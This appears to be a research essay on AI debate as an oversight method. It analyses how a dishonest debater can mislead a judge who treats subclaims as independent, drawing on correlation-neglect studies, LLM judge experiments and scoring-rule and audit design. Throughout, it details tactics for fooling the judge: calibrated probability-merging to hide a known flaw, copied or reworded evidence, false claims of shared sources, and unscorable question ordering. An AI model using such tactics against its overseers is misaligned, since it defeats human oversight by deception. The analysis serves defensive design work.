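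The problem may be rarer than these constructions suggest. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may often be difficult elsewhere, and the debaters may be able to tell when it is difficult. If so, a judge could give more credit to a long argument on a subject where errors are hard to spread. Nobody has yet shown how to identify such subjects in general.

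Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument unstable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can greatly change the probability of its conclusion, as can happen when a thousand steps all have to hold. Their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so to be safe it rejects both. An honest debater then has to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and for some true conclusions the debater may not be able to find one.

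## What a judge who assumes independence can be led to believe

A judge who has a separate probability for each subclaim still has to combine them into a verdict. If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, the easiest way is to multiply the probabilities.

If the subclaims are evidence for the conclusion, the judge multiplies likelihood ratios instead. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and hears three favourable reports, each from a source that is right two thirds of the time. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. That is correct if the sources make mistakes independently. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the odds should be only 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

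### The Sally Clark trial

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. A study of infant deaths had put the chance of an unexplained cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, in which nobody smoked, at least one parent had a job and the mother was over 26. The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, squared this figure and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million.

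Squaring is correct only if a second death is no more or less likely in a family that has already had one. The Royal Statistical Society objected in October 2001 that the figure had no statistical basis, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. By the Boole–Fréchet bounds, if the rate for one death is 1 in 8,543, the rate for two could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 8,543. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of both would be about 1 in 7.3 million. If it made a second a hundred times as likely, the chance would be about 1 in 730,000.

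The Society also warned against reading 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two babies, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were. A debate judge can make the same mistake by rejecting a conclusion because its subclaims are jointly improbable, without asking how improbable the alternative is.

Clark's lawyers could cross-examine Meadow, as an opponent could in a debate, but neither side called a statistician at the trial. The trial judge cautioned the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics. At a first appeal in 2000, the court heard criticism of the figure but upheld the convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed them in January 2003, mainly because a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed test results. A right of reply protects against a false assumption of independence only if the opponent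 notices the assumption and the judge understands why it matters.

### Persuasion with correlated signals

Meadow seems to have believed his own figure. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) asked how much someone could gain by deliberately exploiting the same mistake. Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat connected pieces of information as independent.

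Their model has a sender, who wants to persuade, and a receiver, who wants to know the true state of the world. The sender designs m signals. For each possible state, she chooses how likely every combination of signals is, and she commits to this design in advance. The receiver sees all m signals and knows exactly how reliable each one is by itself, but believes that they are independent once the state is fixed. If p(ω) is the prior probability of state ω, and μᵢ(ω) is the probability that signal i alone would justify, the receiver's belief in ω is proportional to

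μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / p(ω)ᵐ⁻¹.

The division is needed because each μᵢ already includes the prior, which should count only once. The calculation is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, written in different notation.

The main theorem is that the sender can choose any target belief for each state and, with enough signals, bring the receiver as close to that target as she likes, with a probability that approaches 1. The targets may be the opposite of the truth.

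Most debaters would want something simpler, to have the judge accept a claim whether or not it is true. Levy and colleagues show that sending copies of a single report is enough to do this. Suppose the judge gives a claim a 25% chance and will accept it at 50%. If the claim is true, the sender's m reports are all favourable. If it is false, they are all favourable with probability (1/3)^(1/m) and otherwise all unfavourable. Each favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 3^(1/m). The judge multiplies m of these and gets 3, which is just enough to raise the odds from 1:3 to 1:1.

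| Identical reports | Judge accepts a false claim | Judge accepts overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

The more reports there are, the weaker the evidence in each one can be, and a sender can nearly always produce weak favourable evidence for a false claim. The judge correctly assesses how weak each report is, and errs only by multiplying the strengths together as if the reports were independent.

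Sending copies of a signal has limits, though. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and the sender wants the judge to believe a claim when it is false and doubt it when it is true. She succeeds only if the judge becomes at least two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. With one signal, she can do this a third of the time. With copies, she can do it more often but always less than half the time, because a favourable signal has to be more common when the claim is true than when it is false. To reach half or more, she has to make the signals disagree in a planned way.

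With ten reports, the design is as follows. If the claim is true, all ten reports support it one time in three, and the rest of the time exactly four support it and six oppose it. If the claim is false, the pattern is reversed. Each report is right 60% of the time, as the judge believes, since

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%.

A judge who sees four reports for the claim and six against cancels four from each side. The two left over have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 against, and the judge gives the claim a 31% probability. When the claim is true, this happens two thirds of the time. With a hundred reports, each right 52.9% of the time, the judge is misled in about 89% of cases under the same kind of design.

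Auditing one report per case would not reveal this design. A judge who knew the design would never be wrong, because exactly four or all ten reports support the claim only when it is true, and none or exactly six do only when it is false. A judge who assumes independence usually gets the wrong answer from the same ten reports.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender chooses how the signals behave in every state, she may have a great many signals, and the receiver doesn't suspect any correlation. The paper leaves open what happens when the receiver suspects some. A debater has less control than this sender, because she can choose which laboratories to cite but usually can't arrange for six of them to be wrong in exactly the cases she wants. The model also assumes that the sender commits to her strategy in advance. This differs less from AI debate, since training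 largely settles beforehand how a debater will argue in each kind of case.

The model also has no opponent who can answer the sender. In a debate, Bob could tell the judge that the ten favourable reports are copies, and a judge who believed him would count them as one. However, Bob has to know that they are copies, and Alice can deny it.

A rival who only adds more messages may not help either. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021) model competing political campaigns in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*. They find that campaigners can still manipulate voters who understand how informative each campaign is by itself but not how the campaigns are connected.

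Ignoring dependence does not always hurt the receiver. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) considers a receiver who ignores a connection between two features of the world, rather than between signals. This helps him if and only if it makes him underestimate how often he and the sender want the same thing.

### What an expert can gain while staying calibrated

In Levy and colleagues' model, the receiver knows how reliable each signal is. A judge in a debate has to learn this from the debater's record, which the debater can shape. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who gives a probability in every period to a decision-maker who knows nothing else about the subject. The decision-maker compares past forecasts with past outcomes. If they agree closely enough, he treats the new forecast as the true probability and acts on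 it. If not, the expert incurs a penalty for that period, which Jain and Perchet assume is large. The expert knows the true probabilities and cares about what the decision-maker does.

In their example, each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 80%. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. An expert can also pass the test by forecasting 60% and 40%, but not 100% and 0%. She forecasts 60% on two days with a true chance of 80% for every day with a true chance of 20%, so it rains on 60% of those days.

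In general, when a process's long-run frequencies settle down, a calibrated expert can merge true probabilities into their averages (a mean-preserving contraction), but she can't spread them further apart. Jain and Perchet then prove that her best long-run payoff equals what she could get in a one-off persuasion problem if she could publicly commit to a rule for turning true probabilities into forecasts. The test makes her vaguer forecasts credible, as commitment does for the sender in the previous model.

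Suppose a judge relies on any subclaim that a debater puts at 80% or more. Half of the debater's subclaims have a 95% chance of being true and half have a 65% chance. If the debater honestly reports these chances, the judge relies only on the first half. If the debater says 80% every time, the judge relies on all of the subclaims, and the debater is still perfectly calibrated because 80% of them prove true.

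A debater could use this to build an obfuscated argument out of a flaw she has already located. If she knows which one of her hundred subclaims is false, her honest probabilities are 100% for 99 of them and 0% for the other, but she can say 99% for all hundred. She then gets the same calibration score as Alice, who says 99% because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

A proper scoring rule can discourage a debater from hiding a flaw she knows about. Her logarithmic total would be 0 if she reported honestly, but about −5.60 if she said 99% throughout. She will say 99% only if persuading the judge is worth more to her than that difference. In the 80% example, the Brier penalty for merging is 0.15², or 0.0225, per subclaim. But Alice gets no extra penalty for saying 99%, because she believes it.

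Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can pass a calibration test on it by randomizing forecasts in response to past errors, so a good record is not evidence of knowledge either. According to Jain and Perchet, knowledge lets a forecaster gain more from strategic forecasting.

They also consider a decision-maker who runs no test and favours whichever action has done best after each forecast so far. He is at least as easy to exploit. In one example, the expert's best average payoff under the calibration test is 2. She does better against the learner by using two forecasts honestly for half of the game, until he has learned what to do after each, and then swapping their meanings. He adjusts slowly because the old results still count, and her average rises to 28/11, or about 2.55. A judge who learns to trust a debater from accumulated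 results could be exploited in the same way, particularly if the debater can tell when the judge has learned.

Jain and Perchet's decision-maker hears from only one expert, but in a debate Alice has an opponent. If he knew as much as she did, he could answer her 80% with 95% for one subclaim and 65% for another, and audits would soon show that his figures were better. So an informed opponent can separate the probabilities that Alice has merged. He can't win in the same way by giving a better account of how the subclaims depend on each other, because nobody scores that account.

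### Experiments with people

Experiments can test whether human judges would make the mistake that Levy and colleagues assume. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate an unknown number from the messages of four computers, each of which had made its own unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw computer A's estimate and the average of A's estimate with each of B's, C's and D's. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A and the average of A and B can work out B.

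Suppose the estimates are 120, 40, 60 and 100, so the best answer is their average, 80. The second group would see 120, 80, 90 and 110. Someone who averages these gets 100, because A's high estimate is in every message.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (removes the double counting completely) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. In the example, a person at 0.68 would answer about 94. The mistake lowered earnings, which averaged €10.25 in the first group and €12.92 in the second.

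The size of the bias varied a good deal from one version of the experiment to another:

| Version with correlated messages | Median bias |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 |
| High stakes | 0.65 |
| Robustness check | 0.39 |
| Many stimuli | 0.25 |
| Reading time | 0.24 |
| Low complexity | 0.00 |

Higher stakes nearly doubled what people earned but hardly changed the bias. Simplifying the problem by giving people fewer messages to untangle removed the bias for the typical person. Enke and Zimmermann also found that people given the same version of the problem differed widely, and some handled the averages correctly from the start.

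In a 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann report an asset market in which people traded on correlated information. Correlation neglect affected the market's overall outcomes as well as individual beliefs, even though one might expect a market to correct such mistakes because other traders can profit from them.

No one in these experiments tried to mislead the participants, and the instructions explained how the messages arose. An opponent who tells the judge that several subclaims share a source gives the judge roughly the information these participants had, and the median participant still made most of the mistake. The low-complexity result suggests that the opponent would do better to work through the overlap between two subclaims than to describe the structure of the whole argument.

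### Experiments with language models

In AI debate the judge will often be a model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how language models weigh correlated reports when the right answer is known exactly. Two sources each made three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, and gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate the answer.

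Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how many Haiku in effect counted them as.

| Correlation within a source | Exact weight | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
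| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the second and third reports add nothing, but Haiku counted them almost in full. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the prior. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain the gap more than the models themselves do.

A judge in a debate rarely has the exact correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers for dependence with a verbal description at one of four levels, Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had done so in all 998. They could not be expected to match that answer every time without the numbers, but the drop shows how much their accuracy relied on someone else having measured the dependence.

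The researchers also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they are independent. For Haiku, the instruction reduced the average squared error against the exact answer by 0.030 at full correlation and increased it by about the same amount at zero correlation. Opus and Sol, which had been almost exactly right, followed the instruction and became less accurate whenever the correlation was below 1. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by having the judge always assume that reports from one source are copies.

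Models can also recognize that two sources are connected and still treat them as independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. For three claims, the model was asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, and it was right in all ten attempts for each claim. When asked in separate conversations to combine the evidence, it treated a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each claim. On two later claims, an instruction to group the papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none. Five claims are a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same claim show only that the model is consistent.

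Exact copies should be the easiest kind of dependence to spot, and Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that most models discount exact repetition considerably. But Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that repetition had large effects on two small models judging 80 false claims about invented people. Each model saw either one news report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three, and phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they were not simply multiplying the evidence as if each copy were independent. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims.

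Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies, going from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and a debater can easily reword a report.

These experiments had no opponent, but some prompts included a note, like one an opponent might write, saying that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The note had little effect on the two small models. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76% and fewer than it accepted after a single report. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. When a note described the three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the model's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treats such a note as a warning and does not count sources. If a judge behaves like this,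 a dishonest opponent can defeat a true claim merely by alleging that its evidence has a common origin.

All of these tests, on people and on models, used redundant evidence, whereas Alice's factoring argument depends on mutually exclusive flaws. Someone who has learned to ask whether several reports share a source has no particular reason to ask whether a hundred subclaims can all be true at once.

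## Asking for conditional probabilities

A judge doesn't need to assume that subclaims are independent if the debaters must state how each one depends on those before it. Barnes and Christiano made this a rule of their debates to address a problem they called "Dependent Answers". In their example, a dishonest debater, here called Alice, argues that if A and B are both true, Bob's answer to the main question is wrong. Bob is confident of his answer for other reasons, so he believes that A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a 50% probability, a judge who multiplies the two will think that Alice's argument has a 25% chance of holding.

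Under the rule, both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to her earlier questions are right. Alice asks whether A is true and answers yes, so Bob takes A as given when she asks about B. He now says 50% for A and 0% for B given A. The product is zero, which is the probability he assigns to A and B both being true.

The rule protects Bob, who no longer has to concede a 25% chance that A and B are both true. It also exposes Alice to a penalty, because she now has to give a probability for B given A. If she says 90%, she can claim a 45% chance that both are true, but B is false whenever A is true, so her 90% scores badly.

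In practice Bob should rarely say 0%, because the logarithmic penalty for a single mistake would be infinite. Suppose he is 98% sure of his own answer and has no idea which of A and B is false. He should then say 51% for A and about 4% for B given A, which gives Alice's argument a 2% chance of being right.

The rule also works for long arguments. When Alice splits the factoring range into 100 equally likely parts, Bob gives her first subclaim 99%, the second 98/99 given the first, the third 97/98 given the first two, and so on. He gives the 99th subclaim 50% and the last one zero. The product is

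99/100 × 98/99 × 97/98 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think conditioning would solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Conditioning lets Bob state what he knows, so the debaters openly disagree about the chance that all the subclaims are true, but someone still has to find out which of them is right.

### What a lie about independence costs

Conditional answers fit the logarithmic score particularly well. The probability of any combination of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ is a product of conditional probabilities:

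P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a debater's total logarithmic score on the conditional answers equals the logarithmic score on the joint probability those answers imply, whatever order the subclaims come in. The expected total is highest only when the answers imply the true joint distribution, so a debater who misstates the dependence between subclaims now has a lower expected score.

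To see how much, suppose a debater states every marginal probability correctly but falsely claims that the subclaims are independent. On each outcome, she loses the logarithm of the true joint probability divided by the product of the marginal ones. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss is

H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

H stands for entropy, the expected penalty for reporting the true probabilities. The loss, which information theorists call the total correlation, is zero if the subclaims are independent and positive otherwise.

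With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a debater who gives 50% to what happens loses one bit. Each of Alice's 100 subclaims has an entropy of 0.0808 bits, for a total of 8.08 bits. The joint entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, because the single flaw is equally likely to be in any of 100 places. Alice loses the difference, about 1.44 bits, by claiming independence.

That is a small penalty for a lie that raises the apparent chance that Alice's conclusion is true from 0 to 37%. If the subclaims were independent, exactly one would be false 37% of the time. So if a judge audits all 100 and finds exactly one false, that result is only 1/0.37, or 2.7, times as likely under Bob's account as under Alice's. If the judge instead audits ten subclaims at random, Alice's expected loss is about 0.007 bits.

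Alice can't be made to pay much more by being forced into a longer argument. With n equally likely places for one flaw, the loss is (n − 1) log₂(n/(n − 1)), which never exceeds 1.443 bits:

| Subclaims, exactly one false | Chance all are true, if independent | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.44 |
| 1,024 | 37% | 1.44 |

A designer could multiply every score by a large constant and the rule would still be proper, but that would also multiply the penalties for honest mistakes. A debater who says 97% for each of 100 subclaims when 99% is correct loses 1.33 bits, nearly as much as Alice loses for hiding that her argument can't hold.

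Alice can tell a lie that loses her fewer bits than claiming independence does. She could report a mixture, giving some probability c to all her subclaims being true and spreading the rest over the hundred possible places for the flaw. She would then lose log₂(1/(1 − c)) bits, the smallest loss for any report that gives her conclusion probability c. To claim 37% she would lose 0.66 bits, less than half of what she would lose by claiming independence, and her marginal probabilities would rise only from 99% to about 99.4%. She would lose 1 bit by claiming 50%, 3.3 bits by claiming 90% and 6.6 bits by claiming 99%.

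Joint scoring is therefore a much better defence against a debater who needs the judge to be nearly certain than against one who only needs to create doubt. If Alice said her subclaims were either all true or all false, she would assign zero probability to a mix of true and false subclaims, which is what always happens, and her penalty would be infinite.

### Conditions that rarely occur

A conditional probability can be tested only when its condition holds. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes bets that work the same way. In a bet on A given B, one side receives a dollar if A and B both happen, and the other receives a dollar if B happens without A. If B doesn't happen, neither side receives anything.

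This weakens the test of Alice's argument. She says 99% for every subclaim, and Bob's answers differ from hers most where the condition is least likely to hold:

| Subclaim | Bob's probability, given that all earlier ones are true | Chance that all earlier ones are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99% | 100% |
| 51st | 98% | 50% |
| 91st | 90% | 10% |
| 99th | 50% | 2% |
| 100th | 0% | 1% |

Bob's most telling answer, that the last subclaim must be false if all the others are true, is tested in only one debate out of a hundred. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, the debaters assume that Alice's earlier answers are right, so scoring has to stop at the first false subclaim. On average, half of the other subclaims come after it, so Alice's expected loss falls from 1.44 bits to 0.72. To recover the missing 0.72 bits, the judge would also have to ask how likely each subclaim is once an earlier one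 has turned out false. The correct answer would be 100%, but Alice would still say 99%.

The difficulty is worse when the argument rests on several lines of evidence. In the example of the five water laboratories that share a supplier, a bad reference solution spoils all five readings in 1% of cases. Bob knows about the supplier, so he says that if the first reading is correct, the other four certainly are too. Alice claims independence and gives each of those four 99%. They differ by only one percentage point on each reading, and Alice's expected loss over the four is about 0.06 bits.

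Their real disagreement is about what happens if the first reading is wrong. Bob thinks the second must then be wrong as well, while Alice gives that a 1% chance. But Alice answers that the first reading is correct, so under the rule neither of them ever states these probabilities. If the judge asked about both possibilities, Alice's expected loss would rise to 0.32 bits. More than four fifths of that loss would come from the 1% of debates with a bad solution.

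When any one line of evidence would be enough to establish a claim, the judge should ask how likely each line is to hold given that the earlier ones have failed. These answers can be checked only when the earlier lines do fail, which happens less often when the evidence is better.

A dishonest debater might also exploit the order of the questions. If Alice begins with a subclaim that nobody can settle, every later answer is conditional on it, and the judge can't score any of them. Under separate scoring, the judge could still score the others. A designer could let the judge or the opponent choose the order, since a full set of answers implies the same joint distribution in any order.

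### The size of the table

A full set of answers quickly becomes too large. Two subclaims need three probabilities: A alone, B if A is true, and B if A is false. A third subclaim needs four more, one for each combination of the first two, and each further subclaim needs twice as many as the one before. For q yes-or-no subclaims the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(q−1) = 2^q − 1.

The full table has 1,023 probabilities for ten subclaims, about a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Barnes and Christiano's rule avoids this growth because the debaters follow only one path through the table, on which all of Alice's answers are right. For q subclaims, that path has q probabilities, and their product is the chance that every subclaim is true. The judge needs only this product if the conclusion depends on every subclaim, but needs more if the conclusion can hold when some subclaims are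 false.

The usual way to shorten the full table is to find subclaims that add no information once others are known. Hanson gives the example of rain on three successive days. If knowing Monday's weather doesn't help you predict Wednesday's once you know Tuesday's, then Wednesday's weather is conditionally independent of Monday's given Tuesday's. You then need five probabilities instead of seven. For a ten-day chain like this, you need 19 instead of 1,023.

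Adding a sixth statement, that the supplier's solution is good, simplifies the laboratory example. If the readings are independent once the quality of the solution is known, the debaters need one probability for the solution and two for each of the five laboratories, or 11 in total. A full table for six statements would need 63.

Statisticians draw such structures as networks, with a link from each statement to those that depend on it directly, and call them Bayes nets. Large ones are practical. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes a forecasting market on foreign events that used this approach for about 100 claims at a time, and a planned one on science and technology with about 1,000. Updating the probabilities in a network can still be hard, since the problem is NP-complete in the worst case, which means no known method is fast for every network.

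The logarithmic score also helps when several people revise the same network. In Hanson's proposed markets, anyone may replace the current forecast, and their reward is the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Hanson proves that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged, and that no other rule does this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Bob could therefore correct one of Alice's conditional probabilities without changing her probability for the condition.

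But somebody has to choose the network, and each link they leave out assumes that one claim doesn't directly depend on another. If Alice omits the supplier, she needs only five probabilities, but even if all five are correct, her estimate of the chance that most readings are wrong is a thousand times too low. She needs fewer probabilities because she treats the readings as independent, and that same assumption misleads the judge.

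Hanson is optimistic about this step. He writes that people find it hard to state probabilities but can usually state conditional independence quickly and confidently. But their confidence may be misplaced, since Enke and Zimmermann's participants often double-counted messages even when the instructions had explained how those messages were connected.

Choosing the links by looking for correlations in past audits isn't safe either. Any two of Alice's 100 subclaims are so weakly correlated that someone who linked only the pairs with a noticeable correlation would probably draw no links and arrive at 37%. With the lamp and its two switches, no amount of data on pairs would reveal a link.

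Alice's argument does have a short and accurate network. If the debaters keep track of whether a false subclaim has already occurred, each new subclaim depends only on that, and 199 probabilities describe all 100 subclaims. But to think of this network, a debater has to know that the flaws exclude each other. Bob knows this and can propose the network, but Alice can propose one without links, and the judge has to choose between the two networks.

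### Scoring rules that barely register dependence

The choice of scoring rule matters more for joint probabilities than for separate ones. Weather and energy forecasters have studied this closely, because they often forecast many quantities at once. Many of their forecasts are sets of simulated scenarios without explicit joint probabilities, so they can't easily use the logarithmic score. A common substitute is the energy score,

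E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and the bars denote distance. Lower scores are better. The rule is strictly proper.

The energy score is strictly proper, but it can penalize errors in correlation only lightly. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, tested it on two normally distributed quantities. When the two were perfectly correlated and the forecaster called them independent, the expected score was only about 7% worse than for a perfect forecast. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast was 0.4, it was less than 2% worse. With more quantities, the penalty for mistaking perfect correlation for independence grows but stays below 15%. The score also penalizes overstating a correlation more than understating it, which gives forecasters less reason to stop assuming independence.

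The same thing happens with Alice's 100 subclaims if we count true as 1 and false as 0. Her false claim of independence makes her expected energy score about 4.6% worse than it would be if she reported honestly. The difference is 4.4% if we use the Brier score on each conditional answer, with every condition included. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is 22% higher.

Percentages like these can mislead, however. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment and found the same small changes, but disagreed about what they meant. They argued that how well a score tells two forecasts apart depends on whether the average difference in score is large compared with its variation from case to case. On that test, with 512 forecasts, they could identify the correct correlation using the energy score or any other rule they tried,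 except one that depended only on marginals. Their defence of the energy score is convincing for a forecaster with hundreds of fully observed outcomes, but a debate judge who can check only a few leaves in each argument doesn't have such a record.

*Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2015) introduces a rule designed to detect wrong correlations. For every pair of quantities, the variogram score compares the forecast difference between the two with the actual difference. In simulations, and with wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado, it distinguished between correlation structures much better than the energy score did.

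The variogram score would be nearly useless against Alice, though. With yes-or-no subclaims, the difference between two of them is 1 if exactly one is true and 0 otherwise, so the score depends only on how often each pair differs. Any two of her subclaims differ 2% of the time, compared with 1.98% if they were independent. Falsely claiming independence worsens her expected score by about two parts in a million. For the lamp and its switches, the same false claim wouldn't change the expected score at all.

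The variogram score is much better at detecting a shared cause. A hundred readings from one instrument never disagree, but a debater who calls them independent gives every pair a 1.98% chance of disagreeing. A designer who used the score would therefore catch debaters who hide a common source but miss those who hide that flaws are mutually exclusive.

The variogram score also can't replace scoring each subclaim separately because, as Pic and colleagues point out, it doesn't detect an equal bias in all the quantities. A debater who said that every subclaim was certainly true would get the same score as one who said that every subclaim was certainly false. Ziel and Berk propose combining a score for the marginals with a separate score for dependence, but they can guarantee strict propriety only for continuous quantities, which excludes statements that are either true or false.

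Debate designers need substitutes for the logarithmic score less than forecasters do, because debaters who state conditional probabilities have given an explicit probability to every outcome those statements cover. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the logarithmic score as the optimal way to tell a wrong distribution from the true one. It also stresses that a proper scoring rule favours the true distribution only on average, and that common rules can miss serious errors when there are few observations.

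Even with a sensitive rule, the choice of what to score matters. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, trained a model to forecast five weather variables together at 96 Korean stations. When they replaced its correlations with independence and kept the marginals fixed, the joint logarithmic score worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, or 3.3 to 6.6 bits. Two of the variables were nearly identical measures of air pressure, which helps explain the large penalty. They also scored only the forecast of a combination of hot and dry weather that occurs about 0.5% of the time. There, replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score by between −4.2% and +0.7%. Lower is better, so the forecasts without the learned correlations often looked slightly better. A judge who scores only the probability that the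 whole argument holds could likewise miss that a debater has described its parts wrongly.

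## Checking joint claims against outcomes

To score a joint claim, the judge must compare it with outcomes from the same debate, and each outcome requires an audit. How those audits are spread across debates strongly affects how much the judge learns about dependence between subclaims.

### One leaf per debate

A judge who opens (audits) one random leaf in each of many unrelated debates learns nothing about dependence, and choosing each leaf in the light of earlier results doesn't help. Whatever happened in the earlier debates, the chosen leaf is true with its own marginal probability. The probability of the whole record of results is therefore

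P(record) = product over all debates of [chance of choosing that leaf] × [p if it was true, 1 − p if it was false],

where p is the marginal probability of the chosen leaf. No joint probability appears in the formula, so a test that wrongly rejects honest claims of independence 5% of the time will reject false ones 5% of the time too, after ten debates or ten million.

The proof holds under two conditions. First, the debates must be unrelated. If one bad batch of reference solution spoiled every water test in March, the single leaf opened in each debate that month would be false, and the judge would notice the run of false leaves. Second, the choice of leaf must not depend on which leaves are true. Ordinary debate violates this condition by design, because Bob points the judge to the leaf he believes is false. In an obfuscated argument he doesn't know which leaf is false, so his choice is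 no better than a random one.

### Two leaves, or all of them

Now suppose Alice says her 100 factoring subclaims are independent, and the judge opens two random leaves in each debate. The table shows how often each result occurs if exactly one subclaim is false, if the subclaims are independent, and if a shared cause makes them all fail together.

| Result | Exactly one flaw | Independent | Shared cause |
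|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 98% | 98.01% | 99% |
| One false | 2% | 1.98% | 0% |
| Both false | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |

If the leaves were independent, both leaves in a pair would be false in one pair out of 10,000 on average. In Alice's debates this never happens, so the only evidence against her is a long run of pairs without a double failure. Under independence, the probability of no double failure in N pairs is 0.9999ᴺ, which falls below 5% at about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 leaves.

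Opening four debates in full requires opening only 400 leaves. Each debate contains exactly one false leaf. If the subclaims were independent, this would happen in a single debate 37% of the time and in all four about 2% of the time (0.37⁴). Three such debates would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level, with a probability of 5.05%.

Between these extremes, the judge can open part of each debate. The next table gives roughly how many debates it takes for the results to become 20 times as likely under "exactly one flaw" as under independence.

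| Leaves opened per debate | Debates | Leaves in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough | – |
| 2 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 640 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |

The evidence comes from comparing leaves within a debate, so it grows at least as fast as the number of pairs. Ten leaves make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a debater in training falsely claims independence, the expected penalty from opening all 100 leaves of one debate is about 200 times the expected penalty from opening 100 leaves as 50 pairs, each from a different debate.

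However, concentrating audits in a few debates makes it harder to estimate how often readings are wrong. If one instrument took all 100 readings in a debate, opening every leaf reveals no more about that error rate than opening one. A judge who wants to check both the marginals and the dependence should open single leaves in many debates and every leaf in a few.

Pairs are even less useful for longer arguments. If an argument has n subclaims and exactly one is false, the judge needs about 3n² pairs. For 1,000 subclaims that is three million pairs, whereas checking three debates in full is enough. Barnes and Christiano object that a judge who can check every step hardly needs a debate, but this applies only if the judge checks every debate. A designer who trains on 100,000 debates may be able to audit four of them completely. Even one complete audit is infeasible for the full factoring argument,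 because its number of leaves has 309 digits.

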